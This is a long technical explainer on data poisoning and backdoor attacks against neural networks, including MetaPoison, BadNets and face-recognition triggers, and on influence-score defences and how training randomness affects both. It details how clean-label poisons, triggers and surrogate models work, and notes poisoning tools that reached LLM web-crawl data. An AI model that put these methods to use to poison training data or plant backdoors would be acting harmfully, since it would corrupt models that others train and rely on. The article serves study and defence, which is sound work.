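# Data poisoning that works across random training runs, and defences based on influence scores

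## What is data poisoning, and why does the randomness of training matter to it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples in a training set so that a model someone else later trains on it behaves as the attacker wants. Each added or altered example is called a poison, and the resulting model is called the victim model.

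Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) gave a clear example in *MetaPoison*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including dogs and birds. They picked one bird from the separate test photographs as the target of the attack, then altered a few hundred of the training photographs of dogs so slightly that a person still sees ordinary dogs. A network trained on the altered collection classifies other birds as well as before, but it often labels the target as a dog, even though nobody has changed the target's own photograph.

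Some networks trained on exactly these photographs misclassify the bird and others do not, depending on chance events during training.

### Training, and where chance comes in

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. The training program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct labels a low probability. Next it computes the gradient, which tells how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. It moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction and goes on to the next batch. In symbols,

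$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(B_t;\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss on that batch and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The procedure is stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data and its gradient only approximates the gradient of the full set.

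Poisons make up only a small part of the data used in training. Huang and colleagues used batches of 125 images and trained each victim for 200 epochs, with 400 steps per epoch and 80,000 steps in all. If 500 of the 50,000 images are poisons, a batch contains 1.25 of them on average, and more than a quarter of the batches contain none. How a poison changes the weights depends on their values at that step, because the gradient in the formula depends on $\theta_t$, which depends on every earlier step.

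Training randomness is everything that differs between two runs on the same data. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the main sources:

- the starting weights;
- the order in which the program shuffles the data, and so the make-up of each batch;
- data augmentation, the practice of randomly cropping or flipping each image before the network sees it;
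- random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off some units at each step;
- noise from low-level software libraries, which run faster if they do not have to repeat a calculation in exactly the same way.

The random seed, a single number, fixes most of these choices, but not the noise from the hardware and its libraries. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor were identical once everything else was fixed. On a graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually trains neural networks, the weights diverged between runs within 100 steps.

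Even tiny random differences between training runs can change a network's predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, varying only that source. In every case, two copies disagreed on about 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images. They then changed one weight before training by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three epochs, the changed network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points. Both ended near 90%, but over many such runs the one-bit change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources together. This suggests that learning part of the victim's randomness, such as the starting weights, would probably help an attacker little while any of the rest stays hidden, though Summers and Dinneen did not test poisoning.

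Average accuracy hides most of this variation. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. Their accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Yet 36.2% of the networks classified one particular test image correctly, and the rest got it wrong. Errors on different images were also close to independent, so a run that got one image wrong was not generally a worse run. The seed therefore matters to an attacker who targets a single bird image, even though it has little effect on average accuracy.

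Those networks were small and are now some years old. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each on image classifiers, including newer vision transformers, and on time-series forecasting models. Larger image classifiers produced fewer extreme results than smaller ones, but their spread was no narrower. These results suggest that variation between runs is not limited to small models. However, Coakley and Gundersen measured overall performance, not how often a single prediction flips in a modern network.

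### What the attacker controls, knows and cannot know

Security researchers set out the assumptions behind an attack in a threat model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

The attacker's capability is control over a small share of the training data, called the poison budget. In the dog-and-bird experiments, the usual budget was 1%, or 500 images. A clean-looking attack also has a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most the attacker may change any pixel. Huang and colleagues set it at 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 and allowed a slight colour shift in addition.

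Much training data comes from the open web, and there is now direct evidence that outsiders can get planted material into training datasets this way. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tracked the output of tools that opponents of generative AI have built against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many text datasets derive, stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses running tools of this kind, and 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain. One Nepenthes page from 2025 passed the quality filters and entered FineWeb, a released dataset for training language models.

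This is evidence of access but not of damage to a model. The developers of the tools ran all three addresses themselves, Nepenthes is designed to waste a crawler's time rather than steer a model, and Zhang and colleagues trained no model on what they found. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines another route, public comment sections. For images, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. The altered dogs took up a hundred times that share, so cheap access does not by itself make the dog attack cheap.

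Studies differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. The attacker may know the victim's architecture (the layout of the network), the learning rate, and perhaps the clean part of the data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that poisoning researchers often assume they know the victim's training procedure. An attacker who lacks these details can train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim, make the poisons using that model, and hope they also work on the victim.

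The attacker cannot know the victim's seed, batches or augmentation, mainly because the victim has usually not yet drawn the random numbers when the attacker puts the finished poisons online. An attacker who also runs the training, as a dishonest contractor might, does not face this obstacle. Fendley and colleagues call that case model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning.

### Kinds of attack

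Poisoning attacks have three main aims. A targeted attack, such as the dog attack, is aimed at one test input, which the attacker must have beforehand. Cinà and colleagues note that there is no reason to expect it to work on other inputs, even of the same class. In a backdoor attack, the planted behaviour appears whenever an input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. The attacker can use it on any input, but must be able to add the trigger to that input when the model is in use. An indiscriminate attack aims only to lower the model's overall accuracy.

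The last of these turned out to be hard with clean-looking poisons, though it sounds the least ambitious. When Huang and colleagues used their method against test images in general, error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that the poisons have to satisfy too many constraints at once when every image is a target.

Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. The crudest dirty-label attack labels a photograph of a bird "dog", which anyone who looks at the data can spot. In a clean-label attack, every poison has a label that looks correct to a human. The altered dogs are clean-label poisons because they are real photographs of dogs, with faint changes to the pixels that do the harm. Clean-label poisons also suit an attacker who can't control the labels, because the victim's own staff will look at the picture and label it "dog".

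Finally, an attack's success depends on where the victim's training starts. A victim can train from scratch, starting with random weights, or fine-tune a pretrained model on new data. Huang and colleagues tested both and measured the success rate, which is the share of newly trained victim models that behave as the attacker wants. When the victim fine-tuned a network whose starting weights the attacker also had, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a success rate of 100%. When victims trained from scratch, 500 poisons gave success rates between 40% and 90%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes.

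An older clean-label method, feature collision, failed completely on networks trained from scratch. It alters a poison until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target. This requires a network whose representations are already settled and will stay that way, and a network that starts from random weights has no such representations. According to Huang and colleagues, nobody had shown a clean-label attack that worked on deep networks trained from scratch before 2020.

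### The same poisons in different runs

An appendix to *MetaPoison* shows the problem clearly. Huang and colleagues made 500 poisoned dog images designed to make a model classify one image of a bird as a dog. They trained 300 victim models on the poisoned set and recorded each model's adversarial loss, which is its loss on the bird when "dog" counts as the correct answer. In the form of the loss they used, a value below zero means that the model outputs "dog". The 300 values centred on zero, so about half of the models classified the bird as a dog, even though all of them had trained on the same images.

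The spread came from the victim models' training, not from chance in how the poisons were made. Five more sets of poisons, made with different seeds, each gave almost the same distribution when 300 models were trained on them.

Poisoning more of the training data shifts the whole distribution of losses. In another experiment against the same bird, with a different network, Huang and colleagues trained 72 models at each of three levels of poisoning. Without poisons, every model ended with an adversarial loss above zero. This control matters because clean networks often misclassify ambiguous images, and a success rate on such an image would prove little. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the losses fell on both sides of zero, and with 5% they were all below it. Training was still random at 5%, but the average effect of the poisons was large enough to outweigh the variation between runs.

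Adding more poisons to make the attack more reliable is often not possible, and it gives a defender more to find. The alternative is to make each poison more effective across the possible training runs. A perturbation tuned to one surrogate model can exploit quirks of that model's weights that no victim's model will share. The attacker therefore needs to optimise the average effect across runs, which Huang and colleagues describe as an expectation over starting weights and the paths that stochastic gradient descent may take. Influence measures how much including a training example lowers the loss on a test input, so the attacker needs poisons with high expected influence on the target.

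A useful poison has to work in a large share of training runs, which also helps the defender. A poison that worked in only one run in a thousand would be nearly impossible to tell from noise. The victim, unlike the attacker, also holds the full training set and can retrain on it with and without the suspect examples. But the defender has to know which outputs to check. In the experiment with 72 models per level, accuracy on held-out images was about 80% whether or not the data contained poisons, and the training curves were indistinguishable. Only the loss on one photograph of a bird revealed the attack, and the defender would have had no reason to check that photograph.

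## How is influence defined when every training run gives a different model?

A defender who knew which photograph to check could ask, for each training image, how high the loss on that photograph would be if the network were trained without that image. But comparing one network trained with the image to one trained without it mixes the image's effect with random variation between training runs.

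### Leave-one-out influence

Let $D$ be a training set of $N$ examples, $z$ one of those examples, $z'$ a test input with a label, and $\xi$ the training randomness. Training on $D$ with the random choices $\xi$ ends at the weights $\theta(D,\xi)$. The leave-one-out influence of $z$ on $z'$ in that run is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z,z';\xi) = L\big(z';\theta(D\setminus z,\xi)\big) - L\big(z';\theta(D,\xi)\big)$$

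A positive value means that the loss on $z'$ is lower with $z$ in the training set. When $z'$ is the attacker's target with the attacker's chosen label, $L$ is the adversarial loss. Removing a set $G$ instead of the example $z$ gives the group influence of $G$.

Papers use different sign conventions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in this order, while *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) measures how the test loss changes when an example gets slightly more weight, so a helpful example has a negative score. If the signs in the last two papers are reversed, a positive score means that the example lowers the loss in all the measures.

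Expected influence is the average over training randomness:

$$\bar{\mathcal{I}}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(z';\theta(D\setminus z,\xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(z';\theta(D,\xi))\big]$$

The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so the runs with $z$ and the runs without it don't need matching seeds. But on CIFAR-10, 20 runs on the full training set and 20 more for each of the 50,000 images left out add up to just over a million trainings. Researchers therefore use estimates that need only one or a few trained networks, and these estimates treat $\xi$ in very different ways.

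### Influence functions

Koh and Liang borrowed the influence function from robust statistics. Instead of removing an example, one lowers its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount and works out how the best weights $\hat\theta$ would shift. At the minimum of the average training loss, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Taking $z$ away leaves its pull unbalanced, and the weights slide to a new minimum nearby. If the loss around $\hat\theta$ is roughly a bowl with curvature $H$, they move by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss turns this shift into a change in loss:

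$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{IF}}(z,z') = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z';\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The training gradient on the right measures how strongly $z$ pulls on each weight, and the test gradient on the left measures how much the test loss changes as each weight changes. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. This resistance keeps the weights from moving far in directions where the loss curves steeply, but even a small pull can move them a long way where the loss is almost flat.

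The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which gives it a single minimum, and that training reaches that minimum. Every run then ends at the same weights, whatever the seed, so the formula has no term for training randomness.

Neural networks generally meet none of these conditions. They have many minima, training usually stops before it reaches one, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix, which replaces $H$ with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adds a small constant, called damping, so that the inverse exists. Inverting such a matrix is still infeasible for millions of weights, so EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with a product of two much smaller matrices and then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction.

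Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a convex model, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network, they removed an example and trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing weights. This is a reasonable test of the approximation, but it leaves out most of the randomness a poison has to work despite, because they never retrained the network from new random weights.

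### Following one training run

Unrolled differentiation drops the assumption that training reaches a minimum. It treats the whole run as one long calculation and differentiates through it, step by step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider an example $z$ that enters a batch at step $s$. They ask what the final loss would be if the program had left $z$ out of that batch and otherwise repeated the run exactly. With $B$ examples per batch, $\alpha_k$ for the learning rate and $H_k$ for the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$, the influence is approximately

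$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{UD}}(z,z') = \frac{\alpha_s}{B}\,\nabla L(z';\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\alpha_k H_k\big)\right] \nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and later steps stand to the left in the product. The formula reads most easily from right to left. Training on $z$ nudges the weights at step $s$, every later step multiplies the nudge by a matrix, and the test gradient converts what remains into a change in loss. Take some invented numbers. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature in some direction is 1, each step keeps 90% of the nudge, and after 20 steps only 12% is left. If the curvature is 0.01, 98% is left.

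The approximation is good only if the effect of $z$ is small enough for a first derivative to describe it. It also applies to only one run, because it depends on that run's batches, their order and the weights at every step. Storing all those weights takes a lot of space. Bae and colleagues avoid this with SOURCE, a method that divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature within each segment as statistically constant. They used six saved copies of the weights, whereas full unrolling would need one for every step.

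An example's influence can depend a good deal on when the model sees it during training. Wang and colleagues tracked average influence through the training of Pythia-410M, a small language model. It was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. If a model sees each example only once, a poison's effect therefore depends partly on where the shuffle places it. In the dog-and-bird experiments, which ran for 200 epochs, the model saw every poison at every stage of training, so the order should have mattered less.

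Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, do not remove anything. Their method, TracIn, adds up the falls in test loss at the steps where the program trained on $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{ideal}}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[L(z';\theta_t)-L(z';\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

If every batch holds a single example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the fall in test loss from the start of training to the end. But batches of one would be far too slow in practice, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. In a larger batch the examples move the weights together, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Garima and colleagues get round this with a first-order approximation. When a step is small, the fall in test loss is close to the learning rate times the product of the test gradient and the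 batch gradient, and the batch gradient is just an average over examples. Each example can then have its own share:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(z,z') = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\alpha_t\,\nabla L(z';\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

On a small digit classifier, the estimated and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978. Computing this sum still means replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses $k$ checkpoints, copies of the weights that the training program saved along the way:

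$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{CP}}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\nabla L(z';\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})$$

This version also assumes that the program visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, that the learning rate is constant between them, and that the weights at the checkpoint are close enough to the weights when the example is visited. The choice of checkpoints affects the result, a limitation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also raises. Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the full scores better than the last one, because gradients are small once the loss flattens.

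TracIn leaves out the long product in the unrolled formula, so it counts an example's effect at the step where it is used and ignores how later steps change that effect. The checkpoint version also ignores the order in which a particular run visited the examples. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement on their own ideal definition, because the order will be different in the next run. An attacker would also have reason to prefer this, since they care only about future runs.

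The simplest score is the gradient cosine, which Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, use as a baseline:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\cos}(z,z') = \frac{\nabla L(z';\theta_T)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_T)}{\lVert\nabla L(z';\theta_T)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z;\theta_T)\rVert}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that a small gradient step on $z$ would also lower the loss on $z'$. It depends only on the final weights, so it is informative only if they represent the run well. It also ignores the lengths of the gradients, so it cannot estimate a change in loss, and an example that the network already fits can score as high as one whose gradient is still large.

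A more elaborate method, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), approximates the network with a simpler model built from its gradients, compresses the gradients by random projection and combines a handful of trained networks.

### How far do scores from two runs agree?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested whether an example that is influential in one run is also influential in the next. These older experiments were tiny. They trained small networks to tell 0 from 1 in 1,000 MNIST digits, or A from B in about 800 letters from CoMNIST, a similar collection. For each test image, they scored every training image in two runs and correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

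When the runs differed only in their starting weights, the correlation on MNIST was 0.043 for leave-one-out influence, 0.023 for influence functions and 0.782 for checkpoint TracIn. When they differed only in the order of the data, the correlations were 0.112, 0.071 and 0.849 respectively.

The figure for leave-one-out is the most troubling, because leave-one-out is the true difference between two trained networks rather than an estimate, and researchers had used it as the standard for judging the other methods. It is probably unstable for the reason that Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests. Once $z$ is missing from its first batch, the rest of the run follows a different path, so the final loss differs only partly because of $z$.

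Karthikeyan and Søgaard addressed this by averaging each example's scores over 20 networks trained with different starting weights and data orders. They did this for two separate sets of 20 networks and compared the averages. The table gives the correlations before and after averaging.

| Measure | MNIST, single networks | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single networks | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
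|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| TracIn, ideal | 0.411 | 0.667 | 0.241 | 0.820 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Averaging helped TracIn on both datasets. It helped leave-one-out only on MNIST, and by less than one might infer from the 0.595. The correlation between the two rankings was just 0.130, and the two lists of the most influential tenth of the examples shared about 26% of their members, compared with 10% expected by chance. Influence functions stayed as unstable as before. Karthikeyan and Søgaard noticed that small changes in the damping altered these scores a lot. If an almost flat direction in one network produces enormous scores, that network may dominate the average of all 20, but they did not test this explanation.

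A score can be stable across training runs without being correct. For example, ranking the training images by brightness would give a correlation of 1 every time. The gradient cosine is the most stable measure in the table, but averaged TracIn was best at finding the poisons that Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted as a test.

Newer methods still have this problem. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the positions of two images in the order of the data. A conference poster by Panda and colleagues reports that, for one of these images, the influence-function score fell from 8.65 to 3.42, the TracIn score from 9.86 to 3.87 and the TRAK score from 6.04 to 3.52. They also measured how much the selections of influential examples overlapped between seeds, dividing the number of examples that both runs selected by the number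 that either selected. The overlap was 0.567 for influence functions, 0.564 for TracIn and 0.736 for TRAK. A value of 0.564 means that two selections of equal size share about 72% of their members. Influence functions look much better here than in the older experiments, but the networks and measures differ, so it is hard to say why.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reject the claim that leave-one-out is meaningless, calling it "not broken, just noisy". One example in a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained networks only slightly, so detecting the shift takes many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an image changes the mean loss by 0.01 while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect would take 3,200 runs with the image and 3,200 without it. On this view, 20 networks were too few. The effect of a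 successful group of poisons is much easier to measure, because it is far larger than the variation in loss between runs.

### Beyond the average

Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and treat the whole distribution of outcomes as the thing that an example influences. Let $X$ be the loss on $z'$ after training with $z$, and $Y$ the loss after training without it. Both vary from run to run. They propose several ways to compare the two distributions:

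$$\text{mean influence} = \mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[X]$$

$$\text{variance influence} = \operatorname{Var}(Y)-\operatorname{Var}(X)$$

$$\text{Wasserstein influence} = W_2(X,Y)$$

Mean influence is the same as expected influence. Variance influence is positive if removing the example makes the outcome less predictable. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the distribution of losses with the example must move to become the distribution without it. If both sets have the same number of runs, one sorts the losses in each set, pairs them in order, and takes the root mean square of the gaps. The distance is never negative, so it shows the size of a change but not its direction.

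To see how the measures differ, suppose a defender trains five networks with a group of poisons and five without it, and records each network's adversarial loss. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the attacker's label.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the poison group | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
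| With the poison group | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The mean influence of the group is 4.5. A loss below about 0.69 means the attacker's label has more than half the probability, so the attack succeeds in four runs of five and has almost no effect in run 3. The poisons raise the variance from 0.32 to 4.63, which makes the outcome much less predictable and gives a variance influence of −4.31. The Wasserstein influence is 4.84.

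A different group could bring the loss to exactly 1.5 in every run. Its mean influence would also be 4.5. But a loss of 1.5 gives the attacker's label a probability of 22%, so if the correct label had most of the rest, the attack would never succeed. Expected influence is the easiest quantity for an attacker to optimise, but it doesn't determine the success rate.

In a small curve-fitting problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest mean influence was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the latter barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they picked examples whose removal should reduce the variance, retrained without them, and found that it fell.

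They also give influence functions a new justification, one that does not need a single minimum. Consider how far the weights would have moved by step $t$ if $z$ had been missing, and call this shift $r_t$. Differentiating the training rule gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\alpha_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\alpha_t}{B}\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

where the last term is present only when the batch contains $z$. Each step shrinks the existing shift, and each visit to $z$ adds to it. Late in training, when the weights barely change, the two effects balance on average. Since $z$ turns up in a share $B/N$ of the batches, the balance is at $H r = \frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z)$, or $r=\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. This is exactly the shift in the influence function.

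Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation converges to this limit, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. Their proof requires the learning rate to fall towards zero at a suitable rate, the weights to settle at a local minimum, and the pull of $z$ to have no component along the flat directions there, along with some more technical conditions. In a small regression problem on concrete strength, the correlation between the two sets of predictions reached about 90% late in training.

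The theorem allows many minima, so training can produce many different networks. The influence function predicts how each of these networks would shift if $z$ were removed. To estimate the distribution of networks trained without $z$, one trains several networks on the full data and shifts each by its own predicted amount. A score from one network may not hold for another, so the theorem is compatible with the low correlations between single runs. It explains less well why averages over 20 networks agreed no better. More networks or stronger damping might have improved the agreement, but the theorem's limit may also be a poor guide to real training, which stops after a finite number of steps.

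### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues start with two training examples whose relative influence depends on what the measurement is for. Removing the first raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only with a probability of 10%, so the expected gain is also 0.1 points. Someone who will retrain only once should remove the first, because removing the second will probably change nothing. Someone who can train many models and keep the best should remove the second, because only one of the models needs to gain the full point.

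The f-influence of a group $G$ of training data on $z'$ is defined by a statistical test. A coin toss decides whether a model is trained on the full data or on the data without $G$, and an observer sees only the resulting loss on $z'$. The f-influence measures how reliably the observer could tell which data the model was trained on. If $G$ has no influence, the observer can only guess.

The observer can wrongly conclude that $G$ was missing when it was there, with probability $a$, or that $G$ was there when it was missing, with probability $b$. A stricter rule against one error allows more of the other. The f-influence of $G$ is the trade-off curve that gives the lowest achievable $b$ for every value of $a$. This curve distinguishes a small effect in every run from a large effect in a few runs, whereas the mean can be the same in both cases.

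A curve is awkward as a score, however, and if the curves of two groups cross, neither group is more influential than the other. Panda and colleagues therefore reduce the curve to one number. They compare the observer's task with that of telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, both with a standard deviation of 1:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\Phi^{-1}(b)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the sign of $\mu$ gives the direction of the effect. Suppose the observer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the group missing. At $\mu=0$ the observer overlooks 95% of true removals, at $\mu=1$ about 74%, and at $\mu=3$ only 9%.

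The argument for a single number resembles the central limit theorem. Training consists of many similar steps, each of which reveals a little about whether $G$ is present, and the trade-off curve of such a long sequence approaches the normal form. This is reasonable for small effects that accumulate, but it fits a poisoning attack less well. In the invented example, the loss is close to 0.5 in four runs and as high as ever in the fifth, which does not resemble a bell curve shifted sideways. A single $\mu$ would hide the share of runs in which the attack works, which is what the attacker cares about.

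Measuring $\mu$ directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times with and without $G$. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, instead takes its samples from within one training run. After each epoch, it compares the gradient on the test input with the gradient on a random batch, once with $G$ in the batch and once without. It subtracts the corresponding signal from an auxiliary model to reduce the dependence between successive samples, then looks for the threshold that best separates the two sets. In the experiment on agreement between seeds, f-INE scored 0.938, compared with 0.736 for TRAK, and it needs little enough compute to be used on a language model with eight billion weights. But f-INE uses variation along one run to approximate variation between runs, and a high agreement score does not prove that the two are alike.

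### Why near-duplicates hide one another

Even an exact measurement of expected influence can miss an effective poison. Suppose the group in the invented example consists of 50 almost identical images, and the mean adversarial loss is 1.50 with all of them and 6.0 with none. Removing just one raises the mean only to, say, 1.52, because the other 49 still have almost the same effect on the network. Each poison has an influence of 0.02. The 50 values add up to 1.0, while the influence of the group is 4.5.

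Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate this masking with a simple classifier whose boundary between two classes is held in place by two neighbouring points. Removing one point hardly moves the boundary, but removing both moves it completely. Averaging over more runs will not reveal the effect, because the influence of a single copy is small in every run.

The unrolled formula shows how masking arises during training. When a later batch contains a near-copy of $z$, it adds curvature in the direction in which $z$ pushed the weights, so the factor $I-\alpha_k H_k$ shrinks the earlier push. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text on quantum computing early in a language model's training. Its influence fades if many similar texts follow, but lasts if it remains one of only a few.

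The measures treat duplicate training examples differently. Leave-one-out influence is close to zero for each copy because the others remain in the training set. Influence functions give exact duplicates identical scores wherever they appeared in training, but because the method approximates the removal of one example, the other copies can still hide its influence. Ideal TracIn may give a higher score to the copy used first in training, when there is more loss left to remove. Checkpoint TracIn gives all copies similar scores. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage over leave-one-out, because copies that lowered the loss together still have noticeable scores.

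Park and colleagues observe that the great majority of attribution methods estimate a group's influence by adding up individual scores, either by definition or because they rest on a first-order approximation. They propose testing these methods by retraining on many random subsets of the data and checking whether the summed scores rank the results correctly. Bae and colleagues ran this test with 100 subsets and trained on each one between 5 and 100 times to average out the effect of the random seed.

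Random subsets can fail to show the influence of a group of poisons, though. A random half of a training set with 500 poisons will almost always contain between 215 and 285 of them. If the poisons are near-copies, that may be enough for the attack to work, so there would hardly ever be a clean network to compare with the poisoned ones. To measure the group's influence directly, the defender has to retrain several times with all the poisons and several times with none. The defender must therefore already have a good guess about which examples belong together.

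## Why do simple backdoor triggers survive changes of random seed?

When every poison carries the same conspicuous pattern and the same label, any network trained on them has an easy rule to learn, and it usually learns that rule whatever the seed. The similarity also makes the poisons harder to detect by removing them one at a time, because the network can still learn the rule from the rest.

In a fixed-trigger backdoor attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on some training images and gives them all the same chosen label, so the network learns to use the pattern as evidence for that label. The attacker doesn't have to optimise the pattern and can use something as simple as a yellow sticky note.

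The success rate for the poisoned dogs was a share of trained networks. Papers on backdoors usually report the share of triggered test inputs to which one trained network assigns the attacker's label. We call this second measure "trigger success".

### The first backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. They took handwritten digits from MNIST, added copies with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies a false label. They tried all 90 pairs of true and false digits, and in the worst case the network failed to give the false label on 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, the trigger was meant to make the network read every digit as the next one up, and the network failed to do this on 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an unpoisoned network, so checking its accuracy on them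 would not have revealed the attack. The attack worked with triggered copies making up as little as 10% of the training images. On photographs of American traffic signs, with a small image of a square, bomb or flower as the trigger, networks read 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

But the attacker in this scenario also runs the training, and in some cases Gu and colleagues changed the learning rate or the batch size until training converged. Their results show that a network can hold a backdoor, but provide little evidence about whether it survives a seed that the attacker never sees.

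Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the victim's network nor its clean data and can only add images. The victim trained a face-recognition network from scratch on clean data of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people.

| Trigger | Poisons | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| One particular face photograph | 5 | 100% |
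| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | about 90% |
| Random noise, blended in at 20% (50% at test time) | 115 | 97% |
| Cartoon cat, blended in at 2% (20% at test time) | 115 | 83% |
| Large black-framed glasses, blended in at 20% (100% at test time) | 57 | 7% |

In the first row the poisons and the test inputs are all copies of one photograph with slight random noise. Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment ten times, and it reached 100% every time. The other triggers have to work on any face, so they need more poisons. The black frames nearly failed, perhaps because they cover less of the face than the sunglasses do, but with 577 poisons every pair of glasses in this blended form exceeded 90%.

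### The push on the trigger

Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained by gradient descent, shows why none of these patterns needed tuning. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker wants inputs with the trigger to be classified as 1. The model gives an input $x$ the probability $p=\sigma(w\cdot x)$ of belonging to class 1, where $w$ is the weight vector and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 such that $v\cdot x=0$ for every clean input $x$. Gu and colleagues' corner pixel is a real example, since they checked that it was dark in every clean image. Each poison is $x_j=c_j+s\,v$, an ordinary image $c_j$ plus the trigger at strength $s$, with label 1.

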